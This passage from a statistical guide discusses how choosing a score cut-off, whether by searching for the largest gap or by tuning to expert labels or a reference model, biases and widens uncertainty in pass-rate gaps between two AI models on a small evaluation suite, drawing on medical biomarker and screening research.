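A whole-number score from 0 to 10 allows far fewer cut-offs, so the exaggeration is smaller. In the running example, the paired standard error is at most 8.8 points at any of the five cut-offs. The largest of five independent normal errors averages 1.16 standard errors, and the largest of five positively correlated errors averages less. Picking the largest of the five gaps therefore exaggerates the gap at the chosen cut-off by at most about 10 points on average. The exaggeration is much smaller if one cut-off has a far larger pool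 gap than the others, because the team would then almost always choose that cut-off.

### False alarms from searching

Medical researchers have the same problem when they look for the cut-off on a blood or tumour marker that best separates patients who do well from those who do badly. They often test every possible cut-off and report the one with the smallest p-value. That p-value is based on the largest standardized difference across all the cut-offs searched, which is called a maximally selected statistic.

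*Diagnostic tools for exploring differences in distributional properties between two samples* (2025) relates such statistics to a weighted form of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Unlike the ordinary form, which compares raw gaps, the weighted form divides each gap by its standard error, giving more weight to gaps at very strict or very lenient cut-offs.

In 1982 Miller and Siegmund (not the Miller of *Adding Error Bars to Evals*) worked out the large-sample distribution for two samples of scores, which is the situation of two models that attempted separate items. In the same year Halpern simulated the distribution for small samples. Lausen and Schumacher (1992), in *Maximally Selected Rank Statistics*, extended the theory to statistics based on ranks. Wright, Dankowski and Ziegler (2016), in *Unbiased split variable selection for random survival forests*, give their approximation for the probability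 that the largest standardized difference exceeds a multiplier b when there is no real difference:

P ≈ 4φ(b)/b + φ(b) × (b − 1/b) × ln[ε₂(1 − ε₁) / ((1 − ε₂)ε₁)]

Here φ is the standard normal density, and the search runs from the ε₁ to the ε₂ quantile of the scores. For a search between the 10th and 90th percentiles, the logarithm is ln 81 = 4.39. With b = 1.96, the two terms are 0.12 and 0.37, so a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% has an actual rate of 49%. Bringing the rate back to 5% requires b = 3.05, or 3.15 if the search runs between the 5th and 95th percentiles. The formula gives no finite answer for a search over the whole scale.

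The 49% figure assumes a search over infinitely many cut-offs. Polley and Dignam (2021), in *Statistical Considerations in the Evaluation of Continuous Biomarkers*, simulated a marker unrelated to patients' survival, excluded the top and bottom 10% of its values, and searched the rest for the cut-off with the smallest p-value. With 300 patients, the search found a "significant" cut-off in 37.3% of simulated studies when it tried 50 cut-offs and 43.3% when it tried 300. Altman (1998), in *Suboptimal analysis using 'optimal' cutpoints*, also puts the rate at around 40%.

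A larger suite does not solve this problem. Polley and Dignam found almost the same false-alarm rates with 100, 300 and 500 patients. More data shrink the largest chance difference and the standard error by the same factor, so their ratio stays about the same. A team with 400 items would exaggerate the gap by fewer points than a team with 40, but would find a significant gap between identical models about as often.

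Altman, Lausen and colleagues (1994), in *Dangers of Using "Optimal" Cutpoints in the Evaluation of Prognostic Factors*, gave a shorter correction for searches between the 10th and 90th percentiles. It works for smallest p-values between 0.0001 and 0.1:

corrected p ≈ −1.63 × p × (1 + 2.35 ln p)

A smallest p-value of 0.05 becomes 0.49 after correction, which agrees with the longer formula. For the corrected value to be 0.05, the smallest p-value must be about 0.0023. In the running example, McNemar's test gave 0.021 at cut-off 7. If the team had found that result by searching a finely graded score, the corrected value would be about 0.28. This figure is rough because the formula is for separate samples.

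Corrections of this size have overturned many published findings. Altman applied the formula to a breast cancer study that had searched for the best cut-offs for two tumour markers. One p-value rose from 0.0224 to 0.29 and the other from 0.0028 to 0.06. *Finding Optimal Cutpoints for Continuous Covariates with Binary and Time-to-Event Outcomes* (Williams, Mandrekar and colleagues, 2006) looked for a safe interval between stopping a blood-pressure drug and having surgery. Of 27 candidate cut-offs, nine hours had the smallest p-value, 0.020, which became 0.339 after correction. *False Discovery Rates in PET and CT Studies with Texture Features* (Chalkidou, O'Doherty and Marsden, 2015) reviewed 15 studies that tried to predict cancer outcomes from scans, with 44 patients on average. Nine had searched for a cut-off, and the 15 tested an average of 38 hypotheses each. Chalkidou and colleagues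 corrected the p-values for these problems where they could, and none of the corrected studies still had a significant result.

The formulas overcorrect when the score has only a few levels. A score with K levels has only K − 1 cut-offs. Boulesteix (2005), in *Maximally selected chi-square statistics for at least ordinal scaled variables*, showed that an exact method designed for continuous scores counts chance differences at cut-offs that don't exist. In simulations with three unrelated variables, that method picked the one with ten levels as the best predictor 44% to 50% of the time and the one with three levels only 14% to 19% of the time. Boulesteix's method, which counts only real cut-offs, picked each variable about a third of the time.

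Wright and colleagues describe another approximation, an improved Bonferroni inequality, that can be used for the five cut-offs in the running example. It starts with the false-alarm rate at the first cut-off, then adds, for each later cut-off along the scale, the probability of a false alarm there but not at the one before. With two separate samples and the example's combined pass rates, it gives a false-alarm rate of at most about 18%, which is much less than 49% but still more than three times the nominal rate.

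When both models attempt the same items, the relevant theory is in *Approximating the distribution of maximally selected McNemar's statistics* (Rabinowitz and Betensky, 2000). The paper derives the distribution of McNemar's statistic at the cut-off that makes it largest, and applies the result to levels of a growth factor in men with prostate cancer and matched men without the disease. In an evaluation with shared items, the two models' scores on an item take the place of a matched pair of men.

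### Widening the interval for the number of cut-offs

A corrected p-value shows whether the models differ, but not by how much. To estimate the gap, the team can compute a simultaneous band. This is a set of intervals, one for each candidate cut-off, with a 95% probability that every interval contains the gap on new items at its cut-off. Because the band covers all the candidates at once, the interval at the chosen cut-off contains the gap there at least 95% of the time, however the team chose it.

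The simplest band uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% error equally among the candidates. With five candidates, each interval has a 99% confidence level and a multiplier of 2.58 instead of 1.96. The table shows the effect on Bonett and Price's interval at cut-off 7.

| Cut-offs searched | Multiplier | Width relative to one cut-off | Interval at cut-off 7 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
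| 1 | 1.96 | 1.00 | 2.6 to 35.5 |
| 2 | 2.24 | 1.14 | 0.2 to 37.9 |
| 5 | 2.58 | 1.31 | −2.6 to 40.7 |
| 10 | 2.81 | 1.43 | −4.6 to 42.7 |
| Any from the 10th to the 90th percentile | 3.05 | 1.56 | −6.6 to 44.7 |

The last row uses the multiplier from Lausen and Schumacher's approximation, which is for separate samples, so it is only a rough guide for shared items.

With five candidates, the interval is 31% wider and now includes zero. The team would need about 69 items instead of 40 to get back to the original width. Going from five candidates to ten adds less width than going from one to five, because the multiplier grows slowly. A team that is unsure how many cut-offs it considered can therefore count all ten on the 0-to-10 scale, which makes the interval only modestly wider.

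The same method gives intervals for the cut-offs that the team did not report.

| Cut-off | Observed gap (points) | Ordinary interval (points) | Interval widened for five cut-offs (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.5 | −5.8 to 29.6 | −11.4 to 35.2 |
| 6 | 17.5 | −0.7 to 34.0 | −6.1 to 39.5 |
| 7 | 20 | 2.6 to 35.5 | −2.6 to 40.7 |
| 8 | 10 | −4.9 to 24.0 | −9.5 to 28.5 |
| 9 | 5 | −6.6 to 16.1 | −10.1 to 19.7 |

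Cut-off 7 is the only one whose ordinary interval excludes zero. If a team published only that row and didn't mention the search, readers would think the models clearly differed.

### Which cut-offs count

The correction has to cover every cut-off the team would have been willing to report, including those it rejected after a quick look at a chart. If the team had considered only cut-offs 6 and 7, the interval would just exclude zero. With three candidates, it would run from −1.1 to 39.2 points and include zero. Whether the result is significant therefore depends on how many cut-offs were candidates, which readers cannot work out from the data.

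Particle physicists have a similar problem when they search for a particle of unknown mass, and they call it the look-elsewhere effect. Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons (2026), in *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics*, distinguish a local p-value, calculated as if the physicists had chosen the mass in advance, from a global one that accounts for the search across masses. For the Higgs boson, the ATLAS experiment reported a signal of 5.9 standard deviations locally and 5.1 globally, so the global p-value was about 100 times the local one.

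Grosso and colleagues argue that a global p-value is incomplete unless the analyst states the range it covers. An evaluation team should likewise publish its list of candidate cut-offs. If the team also chose among several graders, metrics or suites by looking at the gap, the list should include their combinations with the cut-offs. For example, five cut-offs under each of two graders make ten candidates.

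Physicists' usual shortcut for this correction doesn't apply to cut-offs. It assumes that the test statistic changes smoothly along the search range, but the gap between two models jumps every time the cut-off passes a score.

### Can a team use a narrower band?

Neighbouring cut-offs share many discordant items, so their errors are correlated. Trying five cut-offs therefore gives fewer than five independent chances of a misleading result. The Bonferroni correction does not account for this correlation, so its intervals are wider than necessary.

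The Šidák correction replaces Bonferroni's 5%/m with 1 − 0.95^(1/m), where m is the number of candidates. It is valid for normally distributed estimates, whatever their correlations. Its multipliers for two, five and ten candidates are 2.24, 2.57 and 2.80, only slightly smaller than Bonferroni's. In the running example, the two intervals are the same to one decimal place.

The improved Bonferroni inequality uses the correlation between neighbouring cut-offs. With the example's combined pass rates, it gives a multiplier of about 2.49 and an interval of −1.9 to 40.0 points. This narrows the interval only slightly, and the method is again based on a formula for separate samples.

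Bootstrapping is another way to estimate the multiplier. The software resamples the items thousands of times, computes the gap at every cut-off in each resample, and records the largest standardized error across the cut-offs. The multiplier is the 95th percentile of these recorded errors. With enough data, it accounts for whatever correlations are present.

Arawjo compared this bootstrap maximum method with Bonett and Price's intervals, widened by the Šidák correction, on small evaluations of 3 to 20 models with a fixed definition of a pass. A method succeeded only when its intervals for all pairs of models were correct at once. On simulated pass/fail data, the Šidák method succeeded 98% of the time on average and 92% in its worst setting. The bootstrap method succeeded 95% of the time when the models were equal and 86% when they differed, but only 3% in its worst setting. Its average success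 rate was 78% with 15 items and 95% with 100. Its intervals were about 13% narrower than the Šidák ones, but that is no advantage when they fail so often.

Arawjo's tests concerned many models, not many cut-offs, and the correlations differ between the two cases. The bootstrap's weakness probably applies to cut-offs too, because pass/fail results contain little information when there are few discordant items. Strict cut-offs leave few of these, and cut-off 9 in the running example has only four. The Šidák correction may well be more cautious for neighbouring cut-offs than it was in Arawjo's tests, but it is still the better choice for suites of a few dozen items. Arawjo found that the bootstrap became more accurate than Šidák at around 200 items.

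The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic gives a band that covers every possible cut-off without a list of candidates. For two separate samples of n items, the band extends 1.36 × √(2/n) on either side of the observed gap, or about 30 points with 40 items. The Wald interval at a single cut-off extends 22 points on either side when both pass rates are 50%. By the counting argument, identical models differ by at least 30 points at some cut-off 5.4% of the time, so 30 points is about right.

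This band is equally wide at every cut-off, so it is wider than necessary where few attempts pass. At cut-off 9 it would run from −25 to 35 points. Even at cut-off 7 it would run from −10 to 50, much wider than the band for five candidates. It is useful mainly when scores are finely graded and nobody recorded which cut-offs the team tried.

### A maximum test for shared items

When both models attempt the same items, the team can test for a difference without using a normal approximation or estimating any correlations. If the models are equally capable, it makes no difference which of the two scores on an item is labelled A's. The test works as follows:

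1. For each item, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the two models' scores.
2. Recompute the gap at every candidate cut-off and record the largest, ignoring its sign.
3. Repeat many thousands of times.
4. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the largest gap is at least as large as the one observed.

Swapping an item's scores between the two models reverses the sign of its difference at every cut-off, so the test preserves the correlations between cut-offs. If each model attempted an item several times, the team should swap all the attempts together. If some items are closely related, it should swap the whole group. Arawjo used the same kind of swapping on real benchmark data to create comparisons with no true difference.

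The counts in the running example are enough to bound the p-value. Treat each discordant item as a coin toss. At cut-off 7, a gap of 20 points or more requires the 12 discordant items to split at least as unevenly as 10 to 2, which has probability 0.039. Cut-offs 5 and 6 each have 13 discordant items, which would have to split at least as unevenly as 11 to 2, with probability 0.022 at each cut-off. At cut-off 8, all eight discordant items would have to favour the same model, which has probability 0.008. At cut-off 9, the four discordant items can produce a gap of at most 10 points. The p-value is at least the largest of these probabilities and at most their sum, so it lies between 0.039 and 0.091.

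A Bonferroni correction of the exact McNemar test would give 5 × 0.039, or 0.19. The maximum test gives a smaller p-value because it accounts for the results that were possible at each cut-off. Including cut-off 9 doesn't raise that p-value, since no result there could have produced a 20-point gap. Whether the maximum test's p-value is below 0.05 depends on how many discordant items the cut-offs share, and the team would need the scores on individual items to find out.

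*Zero and Tail Treatment Effect Heterogeneity Test for Semicontinuous Biomarkers* (2025) uses a similar test in medicine. It chooses the marker level that makes a treatment's effect differ most between patients above and below it, then uses random permutations to find how large that difference would be by chance. It considers only levels that leave at least five treated and five untreated patients on each side. A minimum like this makes sense for evaluations too, if the team sets it in advance.

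According to *BOSS* (2023), Hilsenbeck and Clark compared permutation with two formula-based corrections in a simulation study, and permutation came closest to the rejection rates in independent validation data. For separate samples, *Package 'maxstat'* (Hothorn, 2024) documents software that offers a simulation-based test and several approximations, and it includes a warning that all the approximations are conservative.

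The swapping test shows only whether there is evidence of a difference at any cut-off, so the team still needs a band to show how large the difference might be.

### Cut-offs that make the gap smaller

A developer that wants to release a new model may prefer a small gap. In the running example, it could report the 5-point gap at cut-off 9 instead of the 20-point gap at cut-off 7.

Both models fail every item if the cut-off is strict enough, and pass every item if it is lenient enough. In either case the gap is zero, there are no discordant items, and Bonett and Price's interval runs from −6.6 to 6.6 points whatever the models can do. A developer could therefore make any new model look much like its predecessor by moving the cut-off far enough in either direction, and the narrow interval would make the result look precise.

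Selection error is again part of the problem. A developer who searches for the smallest gap will tend to pick a cut-off where chance helped B, so the reported gap will be too small on average. The simultaneous band corrects for this as well. The interval at cut-off 9, widened for five candidate cut-offs, runs from −10.1 to 19.7 points.

But changing the cut-off also changes the quantity being measured. In the hypothetical item pool, the true gap is 15 points at cut-off 7 and 6 points at cut-off 9. An interval that contains 6 is correct for cut-off 9, but it can mislead a reader who wants to know how often each model reaches a score of 7. Using 40,000 items would almost eliminate the selection error, but the true gaps would still be 15 and 6 points.

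If the team chooses the cut-off with the largest gap, another sample could also lead to a different cut-off, and so a different meaning of "pass". *TMEM164 mRNA in Adult Glioblastoma*, a study of a possible marker for brain cancer, searched for the best cut-off in three groups of patients and found them at about the 25th, 50th and 67th percentiles. High levels of the marker appeared protective in one group and harmful in the other two. None of the three results was significant after correction; the smallest p-value rose from 0.0041 to 0.094. Three teams each reporting the gap at their own best cut-off could disagree in the same way, even if they had tested the same two models.

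*Evaluating the effect of optimized cutoff values in the assessment of prognostic factors* (Lausen and Schumacher, 1996) proposes a joint confidence region for the cut-off and the size of the effect. This makes sense if there is a true threshold to estimate, such as a hormone level at which a patient's risk suddenly rises. A grader's scale from 0 to 10 usually has no such threshold. The right cut-off then depends on how much help to an attacker each score represents, and the gap between two models provides no information about that.

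If nobody can justify a single cut-off, the developer can publish the four counts at every cut-off, along with the band. Readers can then look at cut-off 5 if they care about partial help, or cut-off 9 if they care only about complete success.

To claim that the new model is not far ahead at any of the five cut-offs, a developer can use the highest upper end among the ordinary intervals, 35.5 points, without widening it. This limit can be too low only if the interval at the cut-off with the largest pool gap also ends too low, which an ordinary 95% interval is designed to do about 2.5% of the time. Grosso and colleagues report that physicists similarly correct for the search when they claim to have found a particle, but not when they rule one out at a particular mass.

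## Choosing the cut-off to match human labels or a reference model

Many teams choose a cut-off without looking at the gap, by picking the one that agrees best with experts' judgements or the one at which a reference model passes a set share of the items. Neither method favours a large gap, so these teams don't need the wide band that a search for the largest gap requires. But the cut-off still depends on which 40 items are in the suite, and this can add error to the estimated gap.

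### How an error in the cut-off reaches the gap

Let c₀ be the ideal cut-off, the one the team would choose if it could run the whole item pool, and let ĉ be the one it chose from the suite. If scores are finely graded,

observed gap at ĉ − D(c₀) ≈ [observed gap at c₀ − D(c₀)] + D′(c₀) × (ĉ − c₀).

The part in square brackets is ordinary sampling error. The rest is the slope of the pool gap multiplied by the error in the cut-off.

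The slope depends on how many of each model's scores lie near the cut-off. Let fA and fB be the densities of the two models' scores there, meaning the share of attempts per score point. Raising the cut-off slightly fails attempts that had just passed, so A's pass rate falls by fA per score point and B's by fB, which gives D′ = fB − fA. In the running example, when the cut-off moves from 7 to 8, A loses seven passes and B loses three, so the gap falls by 10 percentage points. When it moves from 6 to 7, A loses six and B loses seven, so the gap rises by 2.5 points.

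Suppose the densities differ by 0.06 per score point and the cut-off has a standard error of 0.8 score points. The cut-off then adds a standard error of 0.06 × 0.8 = 0.048, or 4.8 percentage points. The paired standard error at cut-off 7 was 8.1 points. If the two errors are uncorrelated, the combined standard error is √(8.1² + 4.8²), or about 9.4 points, and the paired Wald interval widens from 4.2–35.8 points to 1.6–38.4 points. A correlation of 0.5 between the errors would raise the combined standard error to 11.3 points, and a correlation of −0.5 would lower it to 7.0.

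The extra error disappears when the two densities are equal at the cut-off, because both models then lose passes at the same rate as the cut-off rises. The densities are equal wherever the pool gap is largest, so a small error in the cut-off changes the gap little there. *Parametric ROC Analysis and Optimal Cutoff Selection under Scale Mixtures* (De Paula, Mouriño and Domingues, 2026) gives the same condition for medical tests, where the two groups are people with and without a disease. A team that searches for the cut-off with the largest gap still exaggerates the gap, for the reasons given in the previous section.

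On a whole-number scale, the tuned cut-off is either ideal or off by at least one point. In the hypothetical item pool, the gap between the models' pass rates is 16, 15 and 11 percentage points at cut-offs 6, 7 and 8. If tuning picks these cut-offs 25%, 50% and 25% of the time, the gap at the chosen cut-off has a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points, which raises the standard error only from 8.1 to 8.3.

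Forty items give a poor estimate of the slope. The 10-point fall between cut-offs 7 and 8 has a standard error of about 8 points, assuming the two models never both scored 7 on the same item. A team would do better to compute the interval for several plausible slopes than to rely on one estimate.

### When the extra error belongs in the interval

For most safety decisions, the target is the pool gap at the cut-off the team chose, even if that cut-off was not ideal. The slope term then drops out, and the ordinary interval is approximately right. Using the same items to choose the cut-off and estimate the gap still creates some dependence, but much less than searching for the cut-off that gives the largest gap.

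The wider interval applies to claims about the ideal cut-off, such as "at the level experts consider useful to an attacker, A is 20 points ahead". It also suits comparisons between results from two developers who each calibrated their own cut-off to expert labels, because part of the difference between their results comes from the calibration.

### Fixing a reference model's pass rate

Suppose the team chose cut-off 7 because B, the older model, passes exactly a quarter of the items there. With the cut-off set this way, B would pass 10 items in every suite of 40, so its pass rate appears to have no uncertainty. But the cut-off itself would vary from suite to suite, which adds uncertainty to A's pass rate.

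To see how, let eA and eB be the amounts by which luck raises the two models' pass rates at the ideal cut-off. If B does better than expected by eB, the team has to raise the cut-off by eB/fB to bring B back to 25%. The higher cut-off lowers A's pass rate by fA × eB/fB. With r = fA/fB, the error in the gap is

eA − r × eB,

compared with eA − eB at a fixed cut-off.

Statisticians study this comparison through the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots one group's pass rate against the other's as the cut-off moves. Let α be B's fixed pass rate and R(α) be A's pass rate at the cut-off that produces it, so that the gap is R(α) − α. For separate samples,

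Var(gap) ≈ R(1 − R)/nA + r² × α(1 − α)/nB.

Li and Yu (2026), in *Design-based causal inference for ROC curves*, derive the same two error terms for randomized experiments, with treated people in place of A and untreated people in place of B. *Inference for ROC Curves Based on Estimated Predictive Indices* (2021) likewise finds that estimating the cut-off for a given false positive rate adds a term absent when the cut-off is fixed.

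If both models attempt the same items, the variance also includes −2r × Cov(A, B)/n. The covariance in the running example is 0.0875. The table gives half-widths for α = 25% and R = 45% with 40 items per model.

| Density ratio r | Half-width, separate items (points) | Half-width, same items (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (B's rate treated as certain) | 15.4 | 15.4 |
| 0.5 | 16.8 | 14.1 |
| 1 (ordinary interval) | 20.4 | 15.8 |
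| 1.3 | 23.3 | 18.0 |
| 2 | 31.0 | 24.9 |

Treating B's 25% pass rate as a known constant gives an interval with a half-width of 15.4 points. With separate items and r = 1, that interval covers the true gap only about 86% of the time. With shared items, treating the rate as known has almost no effect on coverage in this example, but only because the covariance happens to offset most of B's variance.

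When A's scores are denser than B's near the cut-off, r is above 1 and even the ordinary interval is too narrow for the gap at B's true 25% point. In the example, the estimate of r depends on which scores are counted. Seven of A's attempts and three of B's scored exactly 7, a ratio of 2.3, but counting scores of 6 and 7 together gives 13 against 10, a ratio of 1.3. With shared items, the half-width is 28.7 points for the larger ratio and 18.0 for the smaller. Li and Yu offer two estimators of this ratio, one of which needs only the ranking of the scores, but neither can be very precise with about ten attempts.

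A whole-number scale also makes most pass rates impossible to match exactly. Suppose the team wanted B to pass 20% of the items, or 8 of 40. B passes 10 items at cut-off 7 and 7 items at cut-off 8. Li and Yu handle this by counting a fraction of the tied attempts as passes. If a third of the attempts that scored 7 are counted, B has 7 + 3/3 = 8 passes and A has 11 + 7/3 = 13.3, so the gap is 13.3 percentage points.

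### References that almost never pass

A developer may want a cut-off that the old model, B, almost never reaches, so that any pass by the new one stands out. The cut-off then depends on very few attempts. If B is to pass 2.5% of 40 items, for example, the cut-off depends on B's single best attempt.

Early COVID-19 antibody tests needed cut-offs that almost no uninfected person would exceed. *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity* (Pugh, Fosdick and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of setting them from 50 or 200 uninfected samples. Taking the 95th percentile of the observed values worked well when the target was to let 5% of uninfected samples through. When the target was 0.5%, fitting a curve to the highest values and extrapolating worked better. Methods that assumed a normal distribution were considerably biased.

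Their data also show how large r can become. Two methods aimed at the 0.5% target. The cut-off from one was exceeded by 0.7% of uninfected samples and 27% of infected samples, and the cut-off from the other by 2.2% and 63%. Between the two cut-offs, the uninfected pass rate changed by 1.5 points and the infected pass rate by 36, so the density ratio r averaged 24. The same could happen in an evaluation if the new model's scores cluster in the upper tail of the reference model's scores. A cut-off that the reference model passes fairly often is much more stable.

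### Picking the cut-off that experts agree with

When a team picks the cut-off that most often matches experts' labels of which attempts would help an attacker, the choice can depend on very few of those labels.

Suppose experts label all 80 attempts in the running example. Cut-offs 7 and 8 differ only on the ten attempts that scored exactly 7. Cut-off 7 agrees with the experts more often if they judge six of those ten helpful, and cut-off 8 does if they judge four helpful. Changing two labels out of 80 can therefore halve the reported gap, from 20 points to 10. Even if experts would call 60% of such attempts helpful across the item pool, making 7 the better cut-off, a team with a sample of ten would still choose 8 about 27% of the time if it breaks ties at random.

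The agreement rate has another weakness when helpful attempts are rare. If only 5% of attempts are helpful, a cut-off that no attempt reaches agrees with the experts 95% of the time. Vemuri and Srebro (2020), in *Predictive Value Generalization Bounds*, give an example with 10,000 simulated cases in which only one case passes the cut-off with the highest accuracy. They note that choosing a cut-off by accuracy is standard practice in machine learning, and propose using lower confidence limits instead, so that a cut-off resting on one case would score badly.

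Medical researchers often choose cut-offs with the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that a test flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it clears. The index gives the two groups equal weight however rare the cases are. De Paula and colleagues argue that the weights should reflect how common cases are and how serious each kind of mistake is. On data from COVID-19 antibody tests, their cut-off reduced the estimated error, weighted this way, by up to 63% compared with the Youden cut-off. For dangerous capabilities, missing a helpful attempt is probably worse than passing a useless one, which would favour a lower cut-off. The team has to decide how serious each mistake is before it can say which cut-off is ideal.

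### Why the best-agreeing cut-off is so imprecise

When a cut-off is chosen by maximizing agreement on a finely graded score, its error shrinks only with the cube root of the sample size. Halving that error therefore takes eight times as much data, compared with four times for most estimates.

The true agreement rate is almost flat near its peak. A cut-off at distance δ from the best one has an agreement rate lower by an amount proportional to δ². The two cut-offs classify attempts differently only when the score falls between them. The number of such attempts is proportional to nδ, so the noise in the difference between the observed agreement rates is proportional to √(δ/n). We can't use the data to distinguish the cut-offs until δ² is larger than √(δ/n), which happens when δ is about n^(−1/3).

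A cut-off set by a reference pass rate does better because the pass rate changes in proportion to δ near the target, so the usual square-root rate applies.

In *Cube Root Asymptotics*, Kim and Pollard (1990) proved the result for a broad class of estimators, including the maximum score estimator from economics. That estimator chooses the weights in a score so that the score's sign matches a set of yes-or-no outcomes as often as possible. Choosing a single cut-off to maximize agreement is the simplest case. In large samples, the error follows the distribution of the position of the highest point on a random curve minus a parabola, rather than a normal distribution.

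The table shows an odd consequence of the cube root for the gap at the ideal cut-off. It continues the earlier example, with a density difference of 0.06 and a cut-off error of 0.8 score points at 40 items, and assumes the two errors are uncorrelated.

| Items | Sampling error (points) | Error from the cut-off (points) | Combined (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 8.1 | 4.8 | 9.4 |
| 320 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 3.7 |
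| 900 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 4,000 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

Sampling error contributes most of the uncertainty in small suites, but beyond about 900 items the cut-off contributes more. The ordinary interval can therefore be far too narrow for this target on a large benchmark with a label-tuned cut-off.

With scores from 0 to 10, the choice of cut-off becomes more reliable as the suite grows. With ten times as many items, about 100 attempts would score exactly 7, and the chance of wrongly preferring a cut-off of 8 would fall from 27% to about 2%. The cube-root rate applies as long as the steps between scores are small compared with the error in the cut-off, as they would be for a score from 0 to 100.

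### Why the ordinary bootstrap fails, and what smoothing does

Bootstrapping the cut-off, by resampling the labelled attempts and choosing the best-agreeing cut-off each time, gives the wrong answer for its error however large the sample. *Bootstrap-Based Inference for Cube Root Consistent Estimators* (Cattaneo, Jansson and Nagasawa, 2017) explains why. The true agreement rate has a smooth, rounded peak, but the bootstrap replaces it with the agreement rate in the sample, which moves in small jumps and is highest at the chosen cut-off. Resampling reproduces the noise correctly but not the shape of the peak, and the error in the cut-off depends on both.

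Their remedy is to replace the jagged curve in the bootstrap calculation with a parabola. The analyst has to estimate how sharply the parabola bends, for instance by comparing the agreement rate at the chosen cut-off with the rates a short distance either side. Subsampling, which draws samples smaller than the original, is also valid. Both methods rely on large samples, so they offer little to a team with 40 items. Bootstraps that repeat the tuning, which the next section covers, have the same flaw if the scoring scale is fine-grained and the target is the gap at the ideal cut-off.

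Smoothing improves the cut-off itself. The team fits a smooth curve to the agreement rates at all the cut-offs and takes its peak, instead of the highest point of the jagged curve. Attempts on both sides of the peak then help to locate it. The free software *cutpointr* (Thiele and Hirschfeld, 2020) offers several kinds of smoothing and can also average the best cut-offs from many bootstrap samples. Using the bootstrap this way is sound because it is meant to find a steadier cut-off, not to measure the error. In Thiele and Hirschfeld's simulations, averaging and smoothing with a generalized additive model both did better than smoothing splines, which still did better than taking the peak of the unsmoothed curve.

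Most research on smoothing concerns the Youden index. Hsieh and Turnbull compared the convergence rates of cut-offs from raw and smoothed data in *Nonparametric Methods for Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (1996). In simulations for *Semiparametric Inference of the Youden Index and the Optimal Cutoff Point* (2020), smoothed and model-based estimates of the index had smaller errors than the raw maximum at every sample size tested. In one setting, the paper's proposed model-based estimate was still 4.3% too high on average with 50 people per group and 0.7% too high with 200.

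Stronger assumptions restore square-root precision. If each group's scores follow a known family of distributions, de Paula and colleagues show that the error in the estimated best cut-off is normal, with an explicit formula. *Semiparametric Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis in the Presence of an Imperfect Reference* (2026) obtains square-root precision for the Youden index, and for sensitivity and specificity at the best cut-off, even when the labels are sometimes wrong. This is useful because expert labels on an attack attempt will often be wrong. However, the result depends on a model of how the two groups' densities are related, and 40 items are too few to check that model.

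### Evidence from depression questionnaires

Medical researchers have used real data to measure the effects of tuning a cut-off. Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, pooled 100 studies of the PHQ-9, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. The studies covered 44,503 people, of whom 4,541 had major depression. The best cut-off in the full pool, by the Youden index, was 8. The researchers then drew 1,000 random samples at each of four sizes and tuned the cut-off in each sample. *Data-driven methods distort optimal cutoffs and accuracy estimates of depression screening tools* (2021) did the same with 13,255 people who took the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale (EPDS), where the best cut-off was 11.

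| Participants | PHQ-9: sensitivity overstated by (points) | EPDS: sensitivity overstated by (points) | EPDS: samples that found the best cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.4 | 6.5 | 30% |
| 200 | 4.9 | 4.2 | 35% |
| 500 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 53% |
| 1,000 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 71% |

In samples of 100 participants, the tuned PHQ-9 cut-off ranged from 2 to 21 and matched the best value in only 17% of them. When Levis and colleagues used a cut-off of 8 in every sample, average sensitivity and specificity were close to their true values at all four sample sizes. The overstatement therefore came from tuning and not from small samples alone.

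Estimated specificity was within about 1.3 percentage points of the true value throughout. Only about one participant in ten had depression, so a sample of 100 contained about ten cases, and a small change in the cut-off could mean detecting several more of them with little loss of specificity. A dangerous-capability suite with few helpful attempts would have a similar imbalance.

*Bias in Sensitivity and Specificity Caused by Data-Driven Selection of Optimal Cutoff Values* (Leeflang and colleagues, 2008) reports simulations of tuned cut-offs. When true sensitivity and specificity were both 84%, the estimates were about 90% with samples of 40 people and 86% with samples of 200. Smoothing the ROC curve reduced the bias.

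### What carries over to a gap between models

The Youden index is the share of cases above the cut-off minus the share of non-cases above it, so choosing the cut-off that maximizes it is the same as choosing the one that maximizes the gap between two models' pass rates. With 100 participants, tuning the cut-off overstated the Youden index for the PHQ-9 by 7.0 points, the sum of the errors in sensitivity and specificity. A team that chooses its cut-off to maximize the gap introduces the same bias.

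When a team tunes the cut-off to match human labels, most of the resulting error in the pass rates cancels in the gap. The team is maximizing agreement with experts, which need not favor either model. If the cut-off is too low, both models pass too often. Suppose the density of scores near the cut-off is 0.16 per score point for A and 0.10 for B. A cut-off 0.8 score points too low adds 12.8 percentage points to A's pass rate and 8.0 to B's, but only 4.8 to the gap. The agreement rate is still overstated because it was maximized on the same items, so the team shouldn't quote it as evidence that the cut-off is good.

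A cut-off tuned to match experts' labels is just as unstable, so two teams that tune on different items may define a pass differently.

The errors mostly cancel because both models share one cut-off. If the team calibrated a separate cut-off for each model, with independent errors of 0.8 score points, the resulting pass-rate errors of 12.8 and 8.0 percentage points would combine to an error of about 15 percentage points in the gap.

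The bias also depends on whose attempts the experts label. If they label only A's, the cut-off reflects chance variation in A's results but not B's. For example, if A happens to have several helpful attempts that score 7, the team sets the cut-off at 7 and A keeps all of those passes. Labelling similar numbers of attempts from both models near the cut-off makes this bias roughly cancel.

### Tuning on other models' answers

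A team can avoid using A's and B's results by tuning the cut-off on other models' attempts at the same items. Suppose it sets the cut-off so that a third model, C, passes half of the 40 items. C's pass rate has a standard error of 7.9 percentage points. If 10% of C's scores fall within each score point near the cut-off, the cut-off has a standard error of 7.9/10, or about 0.8 score points, as in the worked example.

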